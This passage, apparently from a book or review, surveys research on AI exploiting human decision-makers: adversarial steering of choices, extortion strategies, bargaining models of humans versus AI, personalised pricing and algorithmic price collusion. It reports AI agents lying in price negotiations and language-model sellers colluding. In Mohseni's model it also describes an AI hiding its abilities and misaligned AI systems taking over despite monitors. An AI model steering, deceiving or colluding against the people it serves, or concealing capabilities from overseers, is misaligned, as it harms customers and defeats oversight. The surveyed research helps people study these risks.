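In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, on this simulated player, because training it directly on humans would have taken far too many games. The adversary learned to steer the simulated player towards a target by controlling what happened after each choice. Finally, they used the adversary on new people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The adversary never talked to anyone, which separates this work from the AI persuasion covered in a later section.

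In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times and won a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The network learned from 484 people. Against 157 new people, the adversary got its target chosen 70% of the time. It did this mainly by placing rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. For people who tended to alternate, it put a reward on the other square just after they had tried it and moved away.

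In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary trained on a model of 770 people's behavior, then chose when the rare symbols appeared over 350 trials for 139 new people. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is small, but the adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and did not see how people responded.

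The third task is the closest to commerce. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People were the investors and the adversary was the trustee. The network learned from 232 people who had received random repayments. One version of the adversary was built to earn as much as possible and faced 209 people. Another was built to make the two sides' earnings equal and faced 155.

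The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Nobody had programmed in this plan, which was much the same as the coffee seller's. The fairness-seeking version succeeded in reducing the gap in earnings, so the same method can also be used in a person's favour.

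The first two tasks show that a program can steer people, but not that steering harms them, since choosing one square over the other is not a loss in itself. In the trust task people did lose money to the trustee, but the comparison was with random repayments, and a shrewd human trustee might also build up trust and then exploit it. Measuring what the investors lost by being weaker would require the comparison described earlier, with an equally capable program.

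### Detecting the steering

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect this kind of manipulation from records of behaviour. It uses the same two kinds of task, choosing between two options and pressing or holding back, and fits an even smaller network, with only four internal units, to people's choices. It then finds the network's attractors, the states it settles into if the same event keeps happening. In the first task, the attractor for repeated unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. This suggests that an option that would normally have lost its appeal kept attracting people even when it went unrewarded. An auditor could fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose attractor had drifted outside the normal range.

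People's earlier behaviour partly predicted how far they could be steered, with a correlation of −0.60 between the initial attractor and susceptibility. This accounts for roughly a third of the variation, so predictions for a single person would often be wrong. About 36% of people resisted, and they tended to be nearly indifferent between the options at the start. A company that controls the rewards could use the same measurement of earlier behaviour to find the easiest targets, and it already has the records that an outside auditor would need to request.

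### Extortion and punishment

People don't only learn from rewards. They sometimes refuse a profitable deal because the other side is taking too much, as they do in one-off bargaining. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma show how much this protects them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Hilbe and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment with this game, described in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. Each player earned 30 euro cents in a round if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other nothing. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, reports that students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was.

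Some of the programs used extortionate strategies, a type that Press and Dyson discovered. The harshest program defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69% of the time if both players had just cooperated, 54% of the time if only the human had, and never if the human had defected. Over a long game, these probabilities force the program's earnings above 10 cents per round to be three times the human's. A human who always cooperates earns about 19 cents per round, and the program earns about 37. If the human always defects, both earn 10, which is about 9 cents less for the human and 27 less for the program.

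Sixteen people faced this program and 14 faced a milder version, while another 30 played against generous programs that let the human earn more. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory predicts. But people eventually punished them by defecting, the only form of punishment this game allows.

People do not always punish extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes longer games in which people knew that their opponent was a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and extortion was the more profitable strategy. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Because the games were both longer and openly against a machine, it is hard to say which difference mattered more.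 If people cooperated because they knew they were playing a machine, they may also put up with treatment from a store's agent that they would resent from a human seller.

Other circumstances also affect extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people playing one another tried to extort, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that extortion is harder to discipline when the extortioner earns a bonus for being competitive. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports more extortion when power is unequal. A large retailer has more power than a single customer, and probably has rivals to beat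 as well.

### How closely people resemble mean-based learners

People's play in the prisoner's dilemma is a fairly clear sign that they are not mean-based learners. For any sequence of moves by the opponent, defecting earns at least 10 cents more per round than cooperating. A no-regret learner would therefore defect almost every time, and so would a mean-based learner that compares its two actions this way. Such a learner would earn 10 cents per round against the harsh extortioner. People who cooperated were taking into account that their own move affects the program's later moves, which the regret calculation ignores. That foresight lets a person earn 19 cents per round instead of 10, but it also lets an extortioner exploit them.

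People also do worse than no-regret learners in some respects. In rock-paper-scissors, a constant-sum game, a no-regret learner's average loss per round would shrink towards zero. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that beat people by predicting their next move from their recent ones. It won partly because people are bad at behaving randomly. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) discusses the much-studied habit of repeating a move that has just won and changing one that has just lost. Someone with this habit reacts to the last round rather than to the whole record.

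A short memory could even help against the coffee machine. In the one-button version, a 50-cent customer who remembered only her last 20 coffees would stop buying after ten overpriced ones, however long the free period had been. The seller would have to keep giving coffee away to bring her back.

People may also respond to regular patterns in rewards, which a learner that only added up rewards would ignore. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a competition between algorithms designed to steer the same kind of two-way choice, with each of 3,521 people facing one algorithm. One algorithm rewarded people at regular, gradually lengthening intervals as long as they kept choosing the target option, and broke off the pattern if they chose the other one.

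An exploiter with the wrong model of the learner gains little. In simulations in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), the best reward schedule for a standard learning algorithm led it to choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed for a different model of choice achieved 53%, slightly worse than the 55% from a rough-and-ready one. Dezfouli and colleagues found the same pattern with their adversaries. An adversary trained on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, reached only 58% against their network model of people, compared with 76% for the one trained on that model. Building the successful adversary required a record of how 484 strangers had played an ordinary version of the game, and a retailer with a loyalty scheme has far more data than that on its own customers.

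## Bargaining against a stronger party

A store must deal with a customer repeatedly to exploit the way she learns. In a one-off negotiation, a person's result depends largely on what each side would have if the talks failed. An AI agent, or the company behind it, can have good alternatives to a deal without being a clever negotiator.

### Dividing 100

Suppose a courier and a delivery company can earn 100 a day by working together, or 20 each alone. John Nash's 1950 solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the courier gets x, she gains x − 20 and the company gains 80 − x. The product (x − 20)(80 − x) is largest at x = 50, so they get 50 each. Nash proved that this is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats identical bargainers identically, gives the same answer whatever units measure each side's payoff, and doesn't change its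 answer when someone removes an option it would not have picked.

Then the company buys automated vans and can earn 70 a day without the courier. It also uses the vans to take the customers she used to serve by herself, so without the company she would earn nothing. Together they can still make 100. The product is now x(30 − x), which is largest at x = 15. She accepts 15 because she would otherwise earn nothing, but she was earning 20 before she dealt with the company. The calculation assumes that both bargain equally well, so her loss comes entirely from the change in their outside options.

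A weighted version of the formula allows for unequal bargaining power. It maximises (courier's gain)^(1−p) × (company's gain)^p, where p is the company's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. When the two are dividing money, each gets their outside option plus a share of what is left in proportion to their bargaining power. With p = 0.8 and the original outside options, the courier gets 20 plus a fifth of the remaining 60.

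| Outside options | Courier's income, equal power | Courier's income, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier 20, company 20 | 50 | 32 |
| Courier 0, company 70 | 15 | 6 |

However hard the company bargains, it can't push the courier below 20 while she can still earn 20 without it.

Bargaining power can come from patience. Suppose two players take turns proposing how to divide 100 points, with at most three proposals. Each rejection reduces the value of a later deal to 60% for the player who proposes first and to 40% for the other. At the third proposal, the first player could demand all 100 points. So at the second proposal, the first player would accept 60, and the second player could keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to the second player at the start, so a purely self-interested first player opens by offering 16 and keeps 84. If the two rates were swapped, the first player would keep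 only 64.

An AI agent loses very little from delay. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, add that an agent can stay firm or friendly throughout a negotiation, while people change their behaviour as they tire or get upset.

### Mohseni's model of humans and AI

Mohseni applies weighted Nash bargaining to humanity and AI, treating each as a single party. They divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans need less to be as well off as before. If s is 3, they need a third of the resources.

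The AI uses its own share to pursue its goal. Its capability, κ, is how much it achieves per unit of resources. The rest of the model consists of these quantities:

- Independence (θ) is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if humans stop supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. They stop if their share falls below a minimum, x̄.
- Conflict costs are what each side loses if bargaining fails. Humans lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, and the AI loses a fraction γ of its full output.
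- Bargaining power (p) covers the AI's other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself.
- Alignment (α) is the weight the AI puts on the human payoff, with the remaining 1 − α on its own goal.

First take an AI that cares nothing for people, so α is 0. Human cooperation adds at most a fraction 1 − θ of its output, so it gains nothing by giving humans a larger share than that. A deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

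θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where x_h is the share humans need to be as well off as before AI. If they need a third, trade can protect them only while the AI's independence is below two-thirds. Capability drops out of the condition because it multiplies the AI's output with and without humans by the same amount.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. The delivery company could have matched the 20 the courier once earned, since it would still have gained by paying her anything up to 30, but it paid her 15. Similarly, as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get either what they would have if bargaining failed or just enough to keep them working, whichever is larger. In one scenario Mohseni works through, where all of the AI's advantages grow together, trade stops protecting humans when the AI's independence reaches about 0.34, although a deal that benefits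 both sides remains possible until 0.67.

Humans can also keep their position by being able to hurt the AI. Even a fully independent AI would rather leave them a third of the resources than face a conflict that would destroy more than a third of its output, although it may be able to leave them less if it bargains hard enough. But the threat has to grow with the AI's output, because damage equal to 40% of that output today would be only 4% after a tenfold increase. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better without humans.

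### Being needed and being replaceable

The AI may depend on human work without depending on any particular human. Suppose a second courier can do the same job, also has nothing to fall back on, and the company needs only one of them. If the first asks for 15, the second can offer to work for 14, and they keep undercutting each other until neither gets more than her outside option. Mohseni proves the same for groups of identical suppliers, however much the AI needs what they supply. Suppliers keep their leverage only if nobody can undercut them, for instance because they bargain as a coalition. Competition among AIs for human partners helps the humans, but it can raise their share to at most 1 − θ.

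In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of people controls something the AI depends on, such as the supply of computer chips. The elite stays above its earlier position without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do so when independence is only 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni gives everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power and as little to lose as the elite, they would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

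### How much alignment is enough

Once the AI no longer needs humans and they can't hurt it, everything it leaves them comes out of its own output, and only alignment can keep them as well off as before. If the AI has all the bargaining power, its alignment α must exceed κ/(κ + m), where κ is its capability and m is the marginal value of resources to humans when they are exactly as well off as before. With s at 3, m is about 1.1, and the threshold is 0.48 for a capability of 1, 0.90 for a capability of 10 and 0.99 for a capability of 100. These figures depend on the units in which the model measures the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the threshold approaches 1 as capability grows.

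This trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. If resources in human hands became productive as fast as the AI did, with s always equal to κ, the threshold would stay at about 0.73.

Alignment also has to survive competition between AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 20% of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%. That is less than the 20% the misaligned systems save, so they take over. If the monitors confiscate half instead, the expected penalty is 25%, and misaligned systems would die out if there were only a few of them. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population,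 they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. In that case, with these numbers, misaligned systems take over once they exceed a fifth of the population.

Humans could halt the development of more independent AI while they still have leverage. In the model, they may do so even when continuing could benefit both sides, because an AI that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep to the current terms once it is stronger. A commitment that would still bind the AI later solves this problem and is easiest to obtain early. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI may gain by hiding its abilities.

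### Assumptions and objections

Mohseni proves what follows from each combination of these quantities, but he assumes which way they move. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and bargains harder, while humans have more to lose from conflict and can do relatively less damage in return. He also assumes that AI systems have insatiable goals and that those that keep more resources spread faster. He accepts that AI might never become fully independent, because new tasks for people could keep appearing.

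The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people could still have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. The supply of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something. To keep their earlier position, they must add more than they need, and it must be something the AI can't get more cheaply from someone else. The courier adds 30 a day and gets 15. Smith makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing, since starving people and using the energy for AI might then be profitable.

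Another objection is that keeping people comfortable would take only a tiny fraction of a vastly richer economy's resources. Mohseni agrees that this reduces how much alignment people need, but an AI with no concern for them still has no reason to give up even that fraction. Such an AI might instead leave people alone, which in the model would protect them, provided they lose nothing when bargaining fails. But they could lose a good deal without violence if AI outbid them for land and energy, much as the company's vans took the courier's customers.

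Institutions are a more promising defence. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed relying on law that all parties accept, and the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts. Mohseni replies that law protects a weak party by penalising those who harm it, so the penalties have to stay large relative to what the AI can produce. If humans can no longer enforce the law, enforcement depends either on another AI, whose own alignment then matters, or on a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. This objection is much weaker for a company that uses AI agents today, because a court can still fine the company more than it gained from a harsh deal.

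Only part of this model of whole populations applies to a single shopper, because a new AI agent at her usual store may leave her outside option unchanged. This puts her in the first row of the courier's table, where a harder bargainer takes more of the gain but can't leave her with less than she could get elsewhere. A freelancer or small supplier is more likely to be in the second row if the company they bargain with is also automating their work. Stores are replaceable too, which helps the shopper just as having two couriers helps the company.

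### People against language models

Few experiments have had people negotiate directly with recent language models, and Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence on how these negotiations compare with those between humans as mixed. The clearest loss for people is in haggling over a price. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students on business-school negotiation courses bargained with GPT-5. In one exercise, the student was selling a property to GPT-5. Over 68 negotiations, the students took 39.7% of the surplus on average and GPT-5 took 60.3%.

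The students were always the sellers and didn't play this exercise against one another, so the seller's role could explain part of the gap. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that human negotiators consistently settled at the midpoint in a different price negotiation. This makes it more plausible that the students did worse because they faced GPT-5, though it can't show how much worse.

People did about as well as their opponents when there was more than a price to discuss. In a job negotiation over several terms, 40 students averaged 53.8% of the surplus, not significantly different from half. They had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, which may have helped. It may also matter that claims about a price are hard to check. Zhu and colleagues found that AI agents bargaining with one another often lied more when price was the only issue. One model's lie rate, as scored by an AI judge,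 rose from 6% to 47%.

An experiment in Osaka had different results. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 people, mostly students, to play ten rounds of the three-proposal game described earlier, either with one another or with GPT-5.4. A self-interested player would open by offering 16, but GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 openings. People offered an average of 41.7 to other people and 38.2 to the AI.

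People who moved first earned 56.3 points against GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4 against another person. Those who moved second earned slightly less against GPT-5.4 (36.7) than against another person (38.0). Averaged over both roles, people earned slightly more against GPT-5.4 than against each other.

GPT-5.4 was a mild opponent partly because of the set-up. Its instructions covered little beyond the rules and the state of play, and it had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't learn how people behaved. It also sometimes played poorly. In 40 of the 41 cases where it rejected an opening offer, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it rejected, after accounting for the cost of delay. Language models can be similarly mild with one another. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers got about half of the surplus in settings where a standard theory predicted 13% to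 20%.

A company can make its agent tougher by changing the instructions. In three experiments by Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), reported in *Brave new procurement deals*, business students or professional negotiators played suppliers selling to a chatbot based on ChatGPT. A competitive version of the chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. The suppliers trusted the competitive version less and were less keen to deal with it again, but this matters little to a buyer who doesn't expect to deal with them again.

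The format of the negotiation can also matter. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers obtained higher prices. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models, found that people either outperformed all the language models or fell behind all of them, depending on the game and the role.

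None of these results isolates how much a person loses by being the weaker player. That would require comparing the person with an AI agent in the same position.

### People and machines in separate games

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and machines play from identical positions, but never against each other. Each game had three players, who each began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90 cents, they could both gain if the first traded it to the second for a green chip.

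In the three-colour version of the game, groups drawn from the study's 216 human participants achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. A Bayesian program built for the game achieved 74% to 80%, depending on the version. It started with every value the other players might place on their chips, then ruled out those that didn't fit the trades they accepted or refused.

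GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its near-tie with people is little evidence about current models. The Bayesian program's results are more informative because they show that the human groups missed a lot of possible gains. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which gives people AI helpers in the same game, attributes the shortfall partly to cautious trades and a preference for fair-looking one-for-one swaps. In a mixed group, a program that could infer people's values might exploit these habits or propose better trades that benefit everyone. Qian and colleagues kept the groups separate, so their results don't show which would happen.

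### Driving a harder bargain with machines

People are less generous towards an opponent they believe to be AI, which gives them some protection. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran a game with 2,234 people in which three players divided 12 points and any two could agree on a split. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and a smaller part from being left out of deals. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds and was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human.

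This toughness helps a person making offers more than one receiving them. In the Osaka experiment, people accepted 86% of the AI's offers below an even split and 85% of such offers from other people. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept these low offers from the AI than from a person. Acceptance rose to 98% when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. A store's agent also earns money for someone else, although customers may feel less sympathy for a retail chain than for a fellow student.

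## Firms' pricing agents and the buyers who face them

Most shoppers pay the price they see or look elsewhere rather than haggle, so a store's pricing agent affects them mainly through the price it sets. An agent can raise that price by working out how much a particular shopper would pay. The agents of rival stores can also learn to keep prices high for everyone, in which case looking elsewhere doesn't help.

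### How a seller prices for one person

Personalised pricing means setting a price for one buyer from data about that buyer. Regulators also call it surveillance pricing. It differs from what is usually called dynamic pricing, where the price moves for everyone with demand or the time of day, as air fares do. (Confusingly, a Maryland law uses "dynamic pricing" for the personalised kind.)

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, reported that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help tailor online prices. According to Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, the inputs included mundane data such as shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in an online basket.

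A seller can't see how much a customer is willing to pay, only whether they bought at the price offered. So it may begin by showing customers random prices. It then fits a statistical model that relates their purchases to whatever it knows about them, and uses the model to estimate how likely a new customer is to buy at each price. If a customer has a 50% chance of buying at $100 and a 30% chance at $150, the seller can expect $50 from the lower price and $45 from the higher one, so with no costs to cover it charges $100.

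Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised pricing with the recruitment company ZipRecruiter in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. The experiment showed that the company's existing price was well below the most profitable one. Moving to the best single price raised expected profit by 55%, and personalising prices added a further 19%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning about customers as a group.

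### Three buyers and a phone case

Suppose Ann values a phone case at $30, Ben at $20 and Cal at $10, and supplying it costs the seller nothing. If everyone has to pay the same price, the seller earns the most by charging $20. Ann and Ben buy, and Cal goes without. Ann ends up $10 better off and Ben breaks even. The total surplus is $50, of which the seller gets $40.

If the seller knows what each of them would pay, it charges Ann $30, Ben $20 and Cal $10. All three now have a phone case and the total surplus rises to $60, but the seller gets all of it. Like Peter's purchase of the piano, this is efficient but leaves the buyers with little or no surplus.

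| What the seller knows | Seller | Buyers | Lost because someone goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals (one price of $20) | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Everyone's exact value | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Only which buyer is Ann (the others pay $10) | $50 | $10 | $0 |
| Estimates that are right 80% of the time | $52 | $4 | $4 |

The third row shows how poorer buyers can gain. The seller recognises Ann and charges her $30, but can't tell Ben from Cal. It earns $20 from them whether it charges $10 and sells to both or charges $20 and sells only to Ben. If it charges $10, Ben gains the $10 that Ann has lost. If Ann is rich and Ben isn't, many people would call that an improvement.

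Real estimates are noisy. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) repeats the example with estimates that are right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be either wrong value. If the seller mistakes Ann for Cal, she pays $10 and gains $20. If it mistakes Cal for Ann, he sees a price of $30 and doesn't buy. On average the buyers keep $4 between them, more than nothing but less than the $10 they had under a single price.

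Estimates that are right less than half the time are useless to this seller, because it earns more by charging everyone $20. As accuracy rises above 50%, buyers' average surplus falls steadily, from $10 at 50% to $2 at 90% and nothing at 100%. But in simulations based on the ZipRecruiter data, Dubé and Misra found that more detailed data sometimes lowered buyers' total surplus and sometimes raised it.

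### Who gains when prices differ

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for personalised pricing. Stores don't know exactly what each customer will pay, so many price below their best guess to avoid losing the sale. CCIA argues that in practice this looks like a discount for people who have shown that they care about price, who often have lower incomes.

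An article in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, replies that a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs gains nothing by buying them at that price. This is true of Cal if the seller knows exactly how much he would pay, but not if the seller charges him $8 to be safe. The dispute is therefore partly about how accurate sellers' estimates are, and better data would tend to favour The Sling's side.

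In the ZipRecruiter study, more than 60% of customers did better with personalised prices than with the best single price, but customers' total surplus fell because those who paid more lost more than the others gained. Dubé and Misra point out that someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off customers might still prefer the personalised prices.

The ZipRecruiter customers were businesses, and willingness to pay doesn't always follow income. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Someone with 3% battery left at midnight will pay a lot for a ride, however poor she is, because her alternatives are bad.

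Personalised pricing can benefit buyers when sellers compete. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) models a market in which buyers choose what to reveal about themselves. A buyer can let the other sellers know that she prefers a competitor. They then cut their prices to cost to attract her, and her favourite has to charge less to keep her. Every buyer in the model ends up better off than without personalised pricing. But a shopper whose phone reports her location and battery level doesn't have this control over what sellers learn about her.

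A study of a ride-hailing platform suggests that personalisation may matter less than who sets the price. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* explains that drivers bid for rides. The researchers calculated that if the platform set uniform prices instead, its profit would nearly triple and riders' welfare would fall by a third. Moving from uniform to personalised prices would then raise its profit by only about 8%. As at ZipRecruiter, most of the extra profit would come from market power that the company hadn't been using.

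### How far prices actually differ

In the best-known test, in 2025, Consumer Reports and two other American groups had nearly 400 volunteers in four cities fill identical baskets on Instacart, a grocery delivery app, from the same stores at the same time. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that 74% of items had at least two prices, and that the gap between the highest and lowest reached 23% for some products. At one Safeway supermarket in Seattle, a box of crackers had five prices.

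Instacart said these were random price tests, not surveillance pricing, and ended them within days of the report. The volunteers' results fit that explanation, since they show that prices varied but don't link the variation to anything about the shopper. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because a seller would also use random prices to begin estimating willingness to pay.

Consumer Reports estimated that Instacart's price differences could cost a household of four $1,200 a year. That figure makes sense for a family that consistently gets the higher prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random on each visit, a family would pay less than its neighbours about as often as it paid more.

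Other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Smalley describes a reporter who changed his browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less than people in San Francisco for the same New York hotel rooms. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over prices that changed with a customer's distance from the store. The supermarket chain Kroger collects detailed data on its shoppers but denies using it to set individual prices.

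The FTC's 2025 report, often cited as proof that the practice is widespread, shows which data companies use but not how much more anyone pays. In October 2026 the agency ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target, Uber, DoorDash and large airlines, to answer questions about using personal data to raise prices. Walmart's answers should be interesting because its chief executive has promised that its assistant won't set prices based on a shopper's income or history.

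### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Pricing algorithms can learn to do this by trial and error, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) shows how in a simple market.

Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit per round from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 4. Prices are whole numbers and supplying the product costs nothing. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each. Either could charge 3, take all the customers and earn 180, but then the other has a reason to go lower. If they keep undercutting each other, they end up charging 1 and earning 30 each.

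Werner's sellers use Q-learning. For each combination of prices in the previous round, the program keeps an estimate of what each price it could charge next is worth in the long run. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × estimated value of the best price next round)

The learning rate α sets how quickly estimates change, and δ, here 0.95, is the weight on future profits. This weight makes collusion possible because it allows the program to learn that undercutting raises profit now but lowers it by more later.

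The most successful program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round, and drops to 1 if either undercut that price. Once both have charged 1, it returns to 4. A rival who undercuts it earns 210 over two rounds, 180 in the first and 30 in the second, but would have earned 240 by keeping its price at 4. Nobody programmed this punishment, and the sellers exchange no messages.

Pairs of Q-learning programs settled at an average price of 3.97 in 1,000 simulations. Pairs of people in the same market averaged 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their third. The programs' advantage largely disappears with three sellers, where programs averaged 2.26 and experienced people 2.40. When all three sellers charge 4, each earns 80 per round. A seller that undercuts the same strategy earns 180 and then 20, which is more than the 160 it would earn from two rounds at 4.

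Other kinds of algorithm usually compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the sales. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended up close to cost. But when neither algorithm in a pair calculated what its other possible prices would have earned, this took a median of 600,000 rounds. At one price change an hour, that is about 68 years, and buyers would overpay for much of that time.

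### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't observe which stations bought the software, so they inferred it from the prices.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same title. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures jumped within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

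Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software elsewhere. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but did not raise them at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted, and there they were almost 40% higher than in areas where none had.

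These figures are for margins, and pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. For a station with a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds 4 cents to the price. The pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because that should also have helped stations without competitors. The stations in fully automated areas also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is consistent with a strategy of punishing rivals who undercut them.

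### Language models as sellers

A store can now ask a language model what to charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which pairs of GPT-4 sellers, told only to maximise long-run profit, soon settled on prices above the competitive level. The plans they wrote for themselves mentioned avoiding price wars.

Lee's own markets had four sellers, run by the cheapest models from four companies, which were set to reason as little as possible. The product cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33, and a cartel would have charged 2.05. When all four sellers used Claude, they earned 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel. The figure was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek.

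GPT sellers captured none of the extra profit available from collusion. Their prices drifted above even what a competent cartel would have charged, so they lost business, and the buyers who remained were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive, because Gemini opened with the highest price. It also earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers it competed with, which priced slightly below it and took its customers. A regulator who fined whichever seller raised the price first would therefore miss the ones that profited most.

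How a company sets up a model can matter as much as which model it buys. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, a model kept prices high against a copy of itself when it saw the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price every round. When models instead received a summary and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell towards cost. In some markets where the models had different set-ups, one held a high price and the other stayed just under it, so both prices remained above cost.

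Telling AI agents not to collude may do little. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which forbidding collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but an outside enforcement system did. Collusion can also involve the platform. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms customers without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

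### People and algorithms selling side by side

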